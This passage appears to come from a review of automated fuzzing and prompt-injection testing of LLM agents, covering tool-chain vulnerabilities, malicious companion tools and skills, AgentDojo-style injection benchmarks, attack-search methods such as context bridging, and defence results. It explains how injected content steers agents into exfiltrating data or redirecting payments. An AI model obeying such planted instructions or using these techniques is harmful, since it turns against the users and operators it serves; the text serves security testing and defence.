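The generated seeds matter most. Without mutation, they found 25 of the 34 flaws, so in most cases the hard part was thinking of the right request. Distance, the usual guide in directed fuzzing, found only one more flaw than random choice when used alone. That difference could easily be luck, but such a small benefit is plausible for programs whose control-flow graphs have so many gaps.

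### What the precision figure leaves out

Precision is the share of reports that are correct, so a fuzzer that reported one real flaw and then stopped would also score 100%. AgentFuzz scores high largely because its oracle reports a flaw only if the test value has reached the sink. The score doesn't account for sinks the fuzzer never reached.

Recall is the share of all real flaws that a method finds, so it accounts for the flaws the method misses. Liu and colleagues report a recall of 97.14% for AgentFuzz, which found 34 of 35 flaws. However, they built the set of 35 from the findings of AgentFuzz and LLMSmith, so a flaw that neither tool could find was unlikely to be in it. LLMSmith found nothing that AgentFuzz had missed.

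The researchers got better evidence by manually checking the code at a random sample of 83 places that AgentFuzz had judged safe. In 78, the user could not control the sink's argument, and in four, a strict check protected the sink. The remaining one was a real vulnerability. AgentFuzz, which looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, missed it because the agent stored the hostile text in one exchange and passed it to the sink in the next.

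AgentFuzz rejected almost 800 places, and a sample of 83 of them contained one missed vulnerability. At that rate, it would have missed nine or ten in total, which would put its recall nearer 80%. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be anywhere from one to about fifty. The comparison by He and colleagues showed that AgentFuzz also misses flaws in agents it can't run.

### Testing the tool without the model

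Much of AgentFuzz's effort goes into getting the model to write a particular argument. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) skip this step in *ToFu* by sending arguments straight to the tool, assuming that an attacker may control anything the model writes. They have some evidence for this assumption, because in tests with six agent frameworks they got the model to pass on tool calls whose arguments an attacker had chosen in full.

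Conventional fuzzing works again once the model is removed. ToFu uses an existing coverage-guided fuzzer to mutate bytes, then converts them into arguments that match the tool's declared format. It uses a language model only at the start, to read the tool's description, select relevant checks and write the first inputs. For example, if a tool is described as reading files "within the workspace", ToFu checks whether any input makes it open a file elsewhere. A crash detector would miss that fault because the tool returns the wrong file and finishes normally.

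Ananto and colleagues tested 273 MCP servers with ToFu, spending 60 seconds on each tool they could reach. They found 508 candidate bugs, then rejected 103 as harmless and 152 as duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 servers. Many are fairly mild. In 115 cases the tool returned hostile text without making it safe for display, and in 58 an input could forge log entries. Only three were command injections.

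VIPER-MCP, an earlier system, rewrites prompts until an attacker's value reaches a sink, and covers command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery. In a rough comparison on the same servers, it confirmed 11 exploits, while ToFu found 74 bugs in those three categories. Some of the gap may come from bugs that VIPER-MCP could not recognise, and some from bugs that the model would not readily trigger. ToFu can't distinguish between these, because it never prompts a model. Its results show developers which tools need repair, while a working prompt from AgentFuzz also proves that someone can exploit the fault through the agent.

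### Chains of tools

AgentFuzz and ToFu both look for a dangerous operation inside one tool. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a danger that builds up across several tools. For example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads one of the results, writes it to a file and executes the file. Each step is a sensible part of the task, but together they let whoever wrote the web page run code on the user's machine.

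The four tools depend on each other in two ways. The search tool returns a web address and the download tool takes one as its argument, which is a direct dependency. The write and execute tools have an indirect dependency, because the content passes through something both can access, in this case a file, though it could be a database record or a cache. An indirect dependency is easy to overlook because the call to the execute tool contains only the file's path, so a check on its arguments would find nothing suspicious.

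ChainFuzzer builds its list of chains backwards. It first searches each tool's code for dangerous functions and keeps the tools whose inputs can influence what those functions receive. These are the sink tools. It then looks for tools that could supply them:

- For direct dependencies, it compares interfaces. If one tool returns a web address, or a larger object that contains one, and another takes a web address, ChainFuzzer links the two.
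- For indirect dependencies, it looks for one tool that stores content and another that can later read or execute it.

Repeating this search from each newly linked tool gives longer chains.

The comparison of interfaces would also link `get_supplier` to `pay_invoice`, a connection that static analysis of variables misses. But ChainFuzzer would not treat the payment as the end of a chain, because it looks for only five kinds of sink: system commands, program code, web requests, database queries and page templates. To test payments, someone would have to add `pay_invoice` to that list and write an oracle that detects wrong payments.

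Matching interfaces produces many chains that nobody would use, such as one from a tool that summarises documents to a tool that creates a database index. ChainFuzzer therefore asks a language model to discard chains that don't form a coherent task. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand and found that 714 of the 740 links were real and 183 of the chains were correct from end to end. These figures again measure precision. The filter may also have removed some chains useful to an attacker, who has no reason to choose only tasks that seem sensible.

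### Repairing the prompt from the trace

Even when a chain is known to exist, an agent may not follow it, because the model may pick another tool, skip a step or use the wrong file name. ChainFuzzer starts with a prompt that spells out the steps in order, runs the agent and records each tool call with its arguments, its result, any error and the model's stated reasoning. If the run leaves the chain, a language model compares the trace with the intended chain and describes what went wrong. A second step then edits only the part of the prompt around the point of failure.

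In the patch example, the agent might download the code and try to execute it without saving it. The trace would show an error from the execute tool because the file does not exist. The missing condition is a saved file, so ChainFuzzer would add an instruction to save the download and use the same path in the next step. It keeps revising the prompt this way until the agent completes the chain in five consecutive runs or the budget runs out. Five successes don't guarantee reliability, since a prompt that works 80% of the time would succeed in five out of five runs about one time in three.

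On the sample of 200 chains, the initial prompts led the agent through the whole chain in 27.05% of runs, and the repaired prompts did so in 95.45%. The share of prompts that succeeded five times in a row rose from 9.5% to 92.5%.

These figures measure how well ChainFuzzer can steer an agent. They don't show how often an agent would follow the same chain in response to an ordinary request, because the prompts tell the agent which steps to take. The repaired prompt is useful mainly for controlled tests, where a tester changes only the content that passes through the chain.

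### What ChainFuzzer found

Wu and colleagues tested 20 open-source applications with 998 tools between them, using GPT-5.1 as the agents' model.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Sink tools | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains with a stable prompt | 2,213 |
| Reproduced vulnerabilities | 365 |
| Vulnerabilities that needed several tools | 302 |

ChainFuzzer found vulnerabilities in all but one application. The test took 68 hours and about 6 million tokens per application, nearly nine times what AgentFuzz used per agent. The models refused many early attempts, but ChainFuzzer reproduced most of the flaws with further attempts, so a single refusal was poor evidence that a chain was safe.

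Without prompt repair, the total fell to 96. Without chain extraction, it fell to 63, the number of vulnerabilities that involve only one tool, so this second result is not very informative.

The 365 vulnerabilities are not directly comparable with AgentFuzz's 34, even though 13 of the 20 applications appear in both tests. ChainFuzzer found only 199 sink tools, so some of them must account for more than one vulnerability, and repairing one tool may close several chains. Its oracles are also broad. They flag a system command if text supplied by the tester influences it, which may be true of any tool meant to run commands. AgentFuzz's findings also have outside support from the CVE numbers, while Wu and colleagues report no comparable confirmation.

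The finding that most flaws need several tools is more robust than the total, although it also depends on how one counts. Every chain ends in a tool that accepts dangerous input, and a tester who calls that tool directly, as ToFu does, might find the same fault. The chain also shows how someone else's content could reach that tool, and so where a developer might block it.

### A malicious tool in the chain

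ChainFuzzer assumes that the tools are badly protected but not malicious. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when one of the installed tools is malicious. The paper defines two attacks. In cross-tool harvesting, the malicious tool collects data that other tools have produced. In cross-tool polluting, it alters what other tools receive or return.

Suppose someone adds a tool to the invoice assistant, described as checking the format of bank details. The model may well call it between `get_supplier` and `pay_invoice`, because checking an account number before a payment seems prudent. The new tool then receives the supplier's account number and can send it to the tool's author, which is harvesting. It can also return a different number, which pollutes the input of `pay_invoice` if the model uses it for the payment. Both attacks can work even if the other two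 tools have no bugs.

Li and colleagues automated this test in a scanner called Chord. Given a target tool, Chord writes requests that require it and generates a malicious companion tool to run before or after it. It then carries out up to three tests:

1. It runs five tasks to see whether the model calls the companion at the intended point. If this works in fewer than three, Chord can revise the companion's description and try again.
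2. It gives the companion an argument that asks for relevant data and checks whether the model fills it in.
3. It has the companion return altered data and checks whether the change carries through.

The researchers collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex and scanned the 66 that they could set up easily and without a paid account. For 50 of these (75%), the agent called the companion tool right before or after the target. Harvesting worked for 48 tools and polluting for 45. Placing the companion before the target worked for 47 tools, while placing it after worked for 35.

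Each tool was tested for five rounds in each position, and one success in either position was enough to count it as vulnerable. This threshold is lenient, since even a 10% chance of success per round would produce at least one success in ten rounds about 65% of the time. The leniency makes little difference to the results for getting the companion called, because the median success rate among vulnerable tools was 100% in the earlier position and 60% to 80% in the later one. Polluting was less reliable. In a follow-up with ten of the vulnerable tools, it succeeded in about 18% of attempts from the earlier position and 41% from the later one. The follow-up also tested four existing defences, and none consistently lowered the success rates.

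The 75% figure best describes agents that already contain a malicious tool. The mistake is a decision fault, the model's choice to trust the companion, so the targets' developers can't fix it by correcting their code. The tested agents ran on GPT-4o, and the scan would have to be repeated to learn how a current model decides.

### When the user is the attacker

A fuzzer that writes prompts plays the part of the user, so whether its findings are vulnerabilities depends on what that user was already entitled to do. A clerk who uses `get_supplier` to delete the company's supplier records, with no right to delete them, is an attacker. If the owner of a one-person firm does the same on a computer and database they control, the agent has only given them a roundabout way to do something they could already do.

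So the test is whether the sink gives the user any power they lacked. In theory, the attacks that Liu and colleagues describe meet this test, because both the remote and the local attackers gain access they did not have before. They also point out that an agent in an isolated container may still hold secrets, such as the operator's key for a paid model. But the same open-source agent can run on a public server or on its owner's laptop, and a flaw that is critical on the server may give the laptop's user no new power.

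In 225 of the 365 vulnerabilities that ChainFuzzer found, the hostile input came through the user's own prompt, so they count as attacks only where the user and the operator are different parties. In the other 140, it came from outside content, such as a web page or a stored file, and the user may be the victim. Even in those cases, the test assumes that the user's prompt takes the agent through the whole chain. People do ask agents to find and run patches, but a request to summarise a web page would not normally lead the agent to call the execute tool.

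| Test | Who supplies the hostile input | When a finding matters less |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | The user | The user already has the agent's permissions |
| ChainFuzzer, through the prompt | The user | The user already has the agent's permissions |
| ChainFuzzer, through outside content | The author of a page, file or record | No user would ask for that chain of steps |
| Chord | The author of an installed tool | The operator installs only tools it has vetted |
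| ToFu | Anyone who can influence the model's arguments | Another guard stops the argument first |

A fault that only the owner has triggered can still be worth fixing, because the supplier's name that damages the database could also arrive in an email. But work on agent skills suggests that testing only the user's prompt would be a poor substitute for testing the other sources. A skill is an installable package of instructions, code and other files that an agent uses to do a certain kind of task. Wang and colleagues built TrustProbe, a fuzzer in which the attacker is the skill's author and the victim is the user, who has only asked the agent to use the skill.

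TrustProbe writes a skill for each path to a sink and puts a unique marker in a field that the attacker controls. It confirms a path only if the run reaches the sink, the marker appears in the sink's arguments and the recorded calls match the path from the source code. It then checks separately for a harmful effect, because a skill that runs a command may be doing what the user wanted. It found 104 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source agents.

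Wang and colleagues then gave the agents the same text as a direct prompt. Only 33 of the 104 vulnerabilities could still be exploited, so a tester using prompts alone might have missed more than two thirds of them. Part of the drop is probably a selection effect, because TrustProbe had refined these texts until they worked as skills, and a fuzzer designed for prompts might have found other wording that worked. The agents also handle skills differently from prompts. For example, the system prompt of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, tells the model to read the relevant skill and follow it.

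Installing a skill gives its author some authority, which makes it harder to say what counts as an attack. Wang and colleagues call a skill's influence over a sensitive operation a failure of trust unless the agent has validated the content for that operation, the user has agreed to that kind of use, or the guard at the sink can still identify the content as coming from the skill. Skills that weren't written for the test can also follow the vulnerable paths. In 2,963 trials with 633 skills from public collections, 743 runs followed one of these paths, and small edits turned 15 of those skills into working attacks.

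## Generating hostile content for agents to read

A fuzzer like AgentFuzz writes the user's request. To test for indirect prompt injection, a tester keeps the request harmless and varies what the agent reads while carrying it out. In every run with the invoice assistant, the clerk would request the same payment to the printing firm, and the tester would rewrite one email in the inbox. A run fails if the assistant does what the email's author wants, such as paying the author's account.

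In such a test, what the user was already entitled to do no longer matters, but harm is harder to detect. Legitimate payments also reach the sink, so the tester can't identify an attack just by planting a test value and checking whether it arrives there. Someone has to decide in advance what the attacker wants and how to recognise when the attacker has achieved it.

### AgentDojo's tasks and checks

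*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this in four simulated workplaces, each with its own tools and invented data, such as an inbox, a calendar or a bank account. A user task is a harmless request, such as paying a bill stored in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same workplace gives 629 test cases.

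| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages, files) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (hotels, flights, restaurants, cars) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 cases, according to Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

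Every task has a hand-written check. For a user task, the check examines the agent's answer and compares the environment before and after the run. For an injection task, it tests whether the attacker's goal was achieved, such as a transfer to a particular account. Each user task also has a list of the tool calls that would solve it, so the tester can put the hostile text where the agent will read it. Otherwise, an agent could pass a test just by never opening the email that contains the hostile text.

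Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. But their fixed checks can overlook partial harm. In one Travel task, the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to an outsider. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both. The check records these runs as failed attacks, even though either action alone could harm the user.

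The benchmark also measures how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, because an agent that does nothing would otherwise look perfectly secure.

AgentDojo's standard attack puts each goal into a fixed template, and small changes to the wording can greatly change the success rate. Against GPT-4o, a version that used no names succeeded in 45.8% of cases, but addressing the model as Claude cut this to 23.7%. Choosing the best of four templates for each case raised the success rate by another 10%. A low attack success rate with one template may therefore only mean that the template was poor. The model results from 2024 are out of date, but researchers still use AgentDojo's four environments. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, covers 13 models from six providers in all four environments.

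### AgentVigil: searching with success or failure alone

AgentVigil automates the search for better wording. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTVIGIL*, assume that the attacker can't see inside the agent and learns only whether each attack worked. Real attackers could learn that much by checking whether the stolen data had arrived. (Some later work calls the system AgentFuzzer. It is separate from AgentFuzz.)

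The seeds are templates with gaps for the model's name, the user's task and the attacker's goal, so the fuzzer can try each template on many cases. The researchers collected them from published work, online sources and their own ideas. AgentVigil then repeats four steps:

1. It selects a promising template.
2. It has a small language model change the template. The model can shorten, expand or rephrase it, write something similar, or combine it with another one.
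3. It runs the agent on a sample of cases with the new template filled in.
4. It scores the template by its success rate, plus a bonus for cases that no earlier template had broken.

The bonus matters because a template that works in only a few cases may still be worth keeping if nothing else had worked in those cases.

AgentVigil selects templates with a rule called UCB1, which adds a bonus to each template's score. The bonus is larger for templates that the fuzzer has selected less often. In its standard form, it is proportional to √(ln *N* / *n*), where *N* is the number of selections so far and *n* is the number of times the fuzzer has selected this template. Suppose that after 20 rounds one template scores 0.6 and has been selected ten times, while another scores 0.5 and has been selected twice. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the totals are about 1.15 and 1.72, so the fuzzer selects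 the second template next. AgentVigil also records in a tree which template came from which. Each selection counts towards the template's ancestors too, which steers the search away from families it has already explored.

Wang, Siu and colleagues ran the search against an agent using o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. On the 142 AgentDojo cases set aside for fuzzing, the handcrafted attacks succeeded 38% of the time. AgentVigil's starting templates succeeded 63% of the time, and ten rounds of fuzzing raised this to 71%. About three quarters of the improvement over the handcrafted attacks therefore came from better starting templates, and the other eight points came from fuzzing.

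The team then took the five best templates and tried them on 173 other cases with four models:

| Model | Handcrafted attacks | AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The templates worked well on new tasks with the model they were developed against, but they did worse than the handcrafted attacks on two of the other three models. An attack developed against one model is therefore a poor test of another, and testers need to repeat the search when the model changes. In the AgentVigil figures, a case counts as broken if any of the five templates worked, which favours AgentVigil over a baseline with fewer templates.

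A second benchmark, VWA-adv, tests agents that use websites, and the attacks on it targeted GPT-4o. The paper reports a success rate of 70% after fuzzing and 36% for handcrafted attacks, although its table of selected templates gives the fuzzing figure as 60%. On unseen tasks, the rates were 59% after fuzzing and 44% for handcrafted attacks.

### VeriGrey: keeping new sequences of tool calls

A failed run provides almost no information if a fuzzer records only success or failure. VeriGrey, the greybox fuzzer by Zhang and colleagues, makes failed runs more informative by recording which tools the agent called and in what order. It uses these sequences in place of the code branches that greybox fuzzers normally track.

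VeriGrey records the calls by wrapping each tool in a few lines of code that log the tool's name and arguments and then run it. The fuzzer starts with one seed for each injection task, made from a standard template, and runs the agent once with each seed. It then picks a seed, writes one or more variants and runs the agent with each. If a variant achieves the attacker's goal, VeriGrey saves the run as a vulnerability. If a variant fails but produces a new tool sequence, it becomes a seed. VeriGrey discards all other variants.

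A seed's energy is the number of variants it receives. VeriGrey adds one for a tool that no earlier run had called, one for a new transition (a pair of tools called one after the other) and one if the whole sequence of calls is new.

Suppose the invoice assistant also has a `send_email` tool, and the attacker wants it to forward a salary letter from the inbox. An ordinary run calls `read_email`, `get_supplier` and `pay_invoice`. Four failed attacks might then go as follows, comparing tool names only:

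| Run | Tools called | New tool | New transition | New sequence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_email`, `get_supplier`, `pay_invoice` | No | No | No | Dropped |
| 2 | `read_email`, `read_email`, `get_supplier`, `pay_invoice` | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | `read_email`, `read_email`, `send_email` | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 4 | `read_email`, `read_email`, `read_email`, `get_supplier`, `pay_invoice` | No | No | Yes | 1 |

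The four runs are identical if we look only at success or failure. The tool sequences show that the first email had no visible effect, the second led the assistant to open another message, and the third led it to send something, though perhaps the wrong letter or a letter to the wrong address. The third email is clearly the best one to develop further.

This feedback can't show progress towards an attack that changes only the arguments of tool calls. For example, if the attacker wants the assistant to pay a different account, the fraudulent run calls the same three tools in the same order as the honest one. Counting every new argument as new behaviour would not help much, because a trivial change to a search term would make a run look interesting.

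### Tying the attacker's task to the user's

Zhang and colleagues also changed how the fuzzer writes its variants. Models have learned to resist instructions unrelated to the user's task, so rephrasing such instructions rarely helps. VeriGrey instead uses a technique the researchers call context bridging, in which a language model writes content that makes the attacker's task appear to be a necessary part of the user's task.

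The model that writes the variants also receives the failed text and the sequence of tool calls it led to, which help diagnose the failure. If the agent never departed from the user's task, the text didn't convincingly link that task to the attacker's. If the agent tried the attacker's task but got stuck, the link worked and the instructions need more detail.

VeriGrey receives the user's actual request, which makes sense for developers testing their own agent. A real attacker would have to guess the request. Guessing is easy for someone emailing an accounts department, where a clerk will eventually ask the assistant to pay an invoice, but harder for someone who plants text on a public web page.

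### VeriGrey's results on AgentDojo

Zhang and colleagues ran one testing campaign for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with each method and model. A campaign ended after 100 runs of the agent, or earlier if the fuzzer had achieved every injection task. The results are the average share of injection tasks achieved at least once, which is not the chance that any single attack works.

| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Difference in points |
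|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

These numbers don't show that VeriGrey is better than AgentVigil. AgentVigil's code was not public, so the VeriGrey team wrote its own black-box fuzzer for the comparison. That fuzzer keeps every variant and alters each one once, without AgentVigil's scoring or tree search. The three models are also old now.

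The table can't be used to rank the models by security, because the same model ran the agent and wrote the attacks in each campaign. A high figure could mean that the agent was easy to manipulate or that the attacks were well written.

VeriGrey's GPT-4.1 result fell by 11.1 points to 59.6% when only the feedback from tool sequences was removed, and to 44.0% when only the link to the user's task was removed. The paper reports the second drop as 25.8 points, although the percentages before and after differ by 26.7. By either figure, the writing mattered more than the feedback, as it had in AgentFuzz.

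The feedback was most useful for hard injection tasks, which need more steps or involve more sensitive actions. Removing it caused a drop of 21.7 points on those tasks and 9.0 on the easy ones. This fits the design, since a long attack can fail at many points and the tool sequence shows how far it got.

### Defences under a stronger test

The researchers also tested four defences on about a third of the benchmark, using GPT-4.1. In one of them, the tool filter, the model lists the tools it will need for the user's task before the agent reads any untrusted input, and the harness blocks all other tools.

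| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | Injection tasks achieved, baseline | Injection tasks achieved, VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 86.5% | 17.4% | 65.2% |
| Marking tool results as data | 81.0% | 36.4% | 67.6% |
| A classifier that stops the run if it detects an injection | 50.4% | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| Tool filter | 81.7% | 12.8% | 17.4% |

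Repeating the request made almost no difference against VeriGrey, though the baseline results alone suggest that it blocks more than half of attacks with no downside. This finding doesn't apply to every fuzzer. In the AgentVigil experiments, the same defence limited AgentVigil's success rate to 12%, compared with 21% for the handcrafted attacks. A defence's score depends heavily on the attack used to test it, even before an attacker adapts to the defence.

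The classifier stopped many attacks but also many legitimate tasks. The tool filter gave the best balance between stopping attacks and allowing legitimate tasks. Unlike the other three defenses, it limits what a deceived model can do. But it offers no protection when the user's task requires the tool the attacker wants, which Debenedetti and colleagues found in 17% of their original cases. The invoice assistant has this problem because it needs `pay_invoice` to pay the printing firm.

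### Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

Simulated agents are simpler than real products, so Zhang and colleagues also tested VeriGrey on Gemini CLI, in the scenario where an attacker controls the security scanner. They ran the agent in a disposable container, where the user's task was to fix a real bug in Django, a web framework, and then run a scan. The team wrote ten injection tasks, such as stealing a secret file or changing system settings. VeriGrey succeeded at nine of the tasks, and the black-box baseline succeeded at six.

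VeriGrey achieved four of the five hard tasks, which involved files outside the project folder, while the baseline achieved one. The attacks exploited Gemini CLI's command-line tool, which, unlike many of its other tools, isn't restricted to the project folder. In one case, the agent twice accepted the attacker's instructions but failed to carry them out, using a different command each time, before a later attempt succeeded. Feedback based only on success would not have distinguished those two near misses from other failures.

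With a tool filter added, VeriGrey's total fell to five and the baseline's to three, and the agent still produced a patch for the bug. One of the baseline's three was a task it had failed without the filter. The filter is unlikely to have made that attack easier, so the result was probably chance, and differences of one or two tasks in this experiment mean little. Gemini CLI also ran without asking for approval during the test, but in normal use a person might have refused some of the commands.

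The OpenClaw study used newer models. From 74 skills that security scanners had flagged in OpenClaw's public collection, the team chose ten whose malicious behaviour would show up in a trace. Only one worked in its original form. VeriGrey then rewrote them, running the agent up to 20 times for each skill. All ten rewritten skills succeeded with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

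Here, testing with the original skills would have been very misleading about the agent's security. But the study had no black-box baseline, so it doesn't show how much tool sequences helped. Its ten skills were also chosen because they were easy to observe, so they don't represent malicious skills in general. In one trace, the output of OpenClaw's model described the skill as a probable attack, but the agent still ran the attacker's command. A tester who checked only for signs of suspicion in the model's text would have marked that run as safe.

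### The model that writes the attacks

Hofer and colleagues compared two ways of searching for injections, GCG and TAP, on 80 AgentDojo cases. GCG uses the target model's internal gradients to choose small changes to the text around the attacker's goal, and usually produces gibberish. TAP uses a language model to write readable attacks. It starts with three attempts, writes three variants of each, keeps the best eight and continues for up to five levels. After each attempt, the language model receives the agent's reply, any tool calls the attack triggered and a score from a second model.

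TAP succeeded in about 45% of runs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared with 24% for GCG, even though GCG had full access to the model. In a smaller comparison, choosing GCG's changes at random worked about as well as choosing them with gradients. Gibberish found on the small model almost always failed against GPT-5.

GPT-5 was much harder to attack. The best TAP attacks succeeded in fewer than 5% of runs, although in 30% of cases at least one of four attempts succeeded. Successful attacks tended to fit in with the user's task, while those that claimed authority and demanded obedience mostly failed. These results, from a different search method and a newer target, independently support VeriGrey's context bridging.

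The choice of model to write the hostile text had a large effect on attack success. Hofer and colleagues used TAP to search for text that would work across many tasks, first with GPT-5-mini writing it and then with GPT-5. The success rate against Qwen3-4B rose from 10.7% to 45.2%, with the target and the search unchanged. An old test result can therefore understate an agent's vulnerability even if the agent stays the same, because attackers gain access to better models.

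Models that write attacks also sometimes refuse. GPT-5-mini at first returned many empty attacks and occasionally wrote one that warned the target not to trust it. Rewording the model's instructions and penalising refusals cut such failures from about 47% to 23% of the searches that found no working attack. A tester who didn't check for refusals could wrongly take the lack of working attacks as evidence that the agent is secure.

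Finally, the scoring model was unreliable. AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 52.3% of the attacks it scored as successful against Qwen3-4B, and 29.4% of those against GPT-5. Rough scores can still guide a search, but the final count of successful attacks requires a more reliable check.

### Testing agents that use a browser

Agents that browse the web read pages that anyone may have written. A page can use formatting to hide text from human readers, or add content after it loads. Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, therefore describes a fuzzer that runs inside a real browser. A language model generates a hostile page, and the fuzzer opens it in an isolated tab. The fuzzer then gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the page, while a monitor tracks what the agent does.

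The oracle is a planted link or button that the agent has no reason to click. A click counts as a successful attack, and the fuzzer uses the result to write the next page. This check rules out most false alarms, but it would miss an attack that changes only the summary, for instance by adding a false phone number.

The design is more useful than the paper's numbers. The abstract reports that browser agents failed in 58% to 74% of cases by the tenth round, but the body describes these figures as illustrative and projected. The experiments also used an in-house simulated agent, so the figures don't measure how any real product performs.

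Wang, Siu and colleagues provide firmer evidence that such attacks can work, though from a single demonstration. They set up a local copy of a shopping site and used an ordinary customer account to post a product review with text that AgentVigil had generated. A user asked the agent to find a screen protector and list the reviewers who mentioned fingerprints. After reading the hostile review, the agent went to a web address the attacker had chosen.

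### Automated testing by developers

Developers can go further than outside researchers because they can train an attacker against their own models and then retrain those models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections, so the model learned from its successful and failed attacks. ITPro reports that OpenAI then trains updated agents against its best automated attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still work. According to TechInformed, the process uncovered a new class of injections, and OpenAI shipped a retrained model in response. Fortune reports that OpenAI still described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

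Working attacks are the end product of AgentVigil and VeriGrey, but here they become training data. An agent trained against one attacker should do well against that attacker, so a fair test needs attacks from another source.

Anthropic tests its browser agent with an internal attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work, making 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of its attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 on its own and in 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards added. The 8.0% figure is more relevant to someone who uses the model in another harness.

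Anthropic's 2026 reports show how much an attack's success depends on what the agent is operating. In February, as VentureBeat reported, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose with further attempts.

The July results for Claude Opus 5 were much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The rates were 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Gray Swan result is a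 reason not to expect every attack on Opus 5 to fail outside those browser scenarios, and neither test covers a deployer's own tools and guards.

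## Stress testing with ordinary requests and unreliable tools

An agent can do harm even when nobody is attacking it. The model may misread an ambiguous request or guess a missing detail, or a tool may return wrong data without reporting an error. A tester can look for these decision faults using only harmless requests and emails.

*INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples of requests about a smart lock that were mishandled by an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One user wanted to let a guest in for an hour the next morning, and the agent entered 29 February 2022, a date that doesn't exist. Another wanted the guest to have access every week, which the lock doesn't support, and the agent granted permanent access. A third said "tomorrow" without giving a time, and the agent granted access for the whole day. A commercial email assistant made a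 more serious mistake when a user told it to reply to a colleague called Sarah with confidential financial projections. It sent them to an address it had made up.

The system that Feng and colleagues built to find such errors now goes by the name *TAI3*.

### Dividing up the possible requests

Testers of conventional software can't try every input, so they often use equivalence partitioning. They divide the inputs into classes whose members the program should treat alike, and test one or two from each. For a field that holds a month, the numbers 1 to 12 would be one class and numbers outside that range would be another.

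TAI3 does this for the arguments of tools. A language model reads a tool's documentation and sorts the possible values of each argument into three categories. If a value is valid, the agent should carry out the request. If it is invalid, the agent should refuse or warn the user, and if it is missing or vague, the agent should ask. Here are two of the five arguments of `PayBill`, a tool much like `pay_invoice`:

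| Argument | Valid | Invalid | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Positive whole number; positive number with two decimals | Zero; negative number | Missing |
| Payment date | Year-month-day; 29 February in a leap year | Month/day/year with slashes; 30 February | Missing |

The full table for `PayBill` has 25 classes. TAI3 generates one plain request for each, so the first round tests every class. But each class concerns a single argument, so the table has no classes for requests that combine two unusual values.

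The table also needs human review. It lists 06/15/2025 as invalid because the tool requires another format, but the user's meaning is clear, and a good agent would convert the date.

### Rewording a request without changing its meaning

TAI3 next tries to make each request harder to interpret while preserving its meaning. For example, it might turn "Pay the printing firm £240" into "Pay the printing firm the usual £200, plus the £40 we held back last month." It uses one language-model query to write new versions and another to discard those that no longer express the original intent. If the agent mishandles one of the remaining versions, TAI3 counts an error.

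Running an agent is slow, so TAI3 first ranks the new versions with a small language model. The score is

Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | reworded request, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

where the *t*ᵢ are the tokens (words or parts of words) that describe the intended action. Suppose the description has three tokens. If the small model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 after reading the plain request, the score is about −0.43. If it gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 after reading the indirect version, the score is about −2.41. TAI3 tests the requests with the lowest scores first, on the assumption that wording which obscures the intent for a small model will also mislead the agent. In the experiments it wrote 15 versions and ran five, and this ranking exposed more errors than choosing five at random.

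When a new rewording strategy, such as splitting an amount across two sentences, causes an error, TAI3 stores a one-sentence description of it. It files the description under the argument's data type and category, and retrieves up to three descriptions when it tests a similar argument. The stored strategies often worked in other domains but usually worked poorly on other data types.

### TAI3's results

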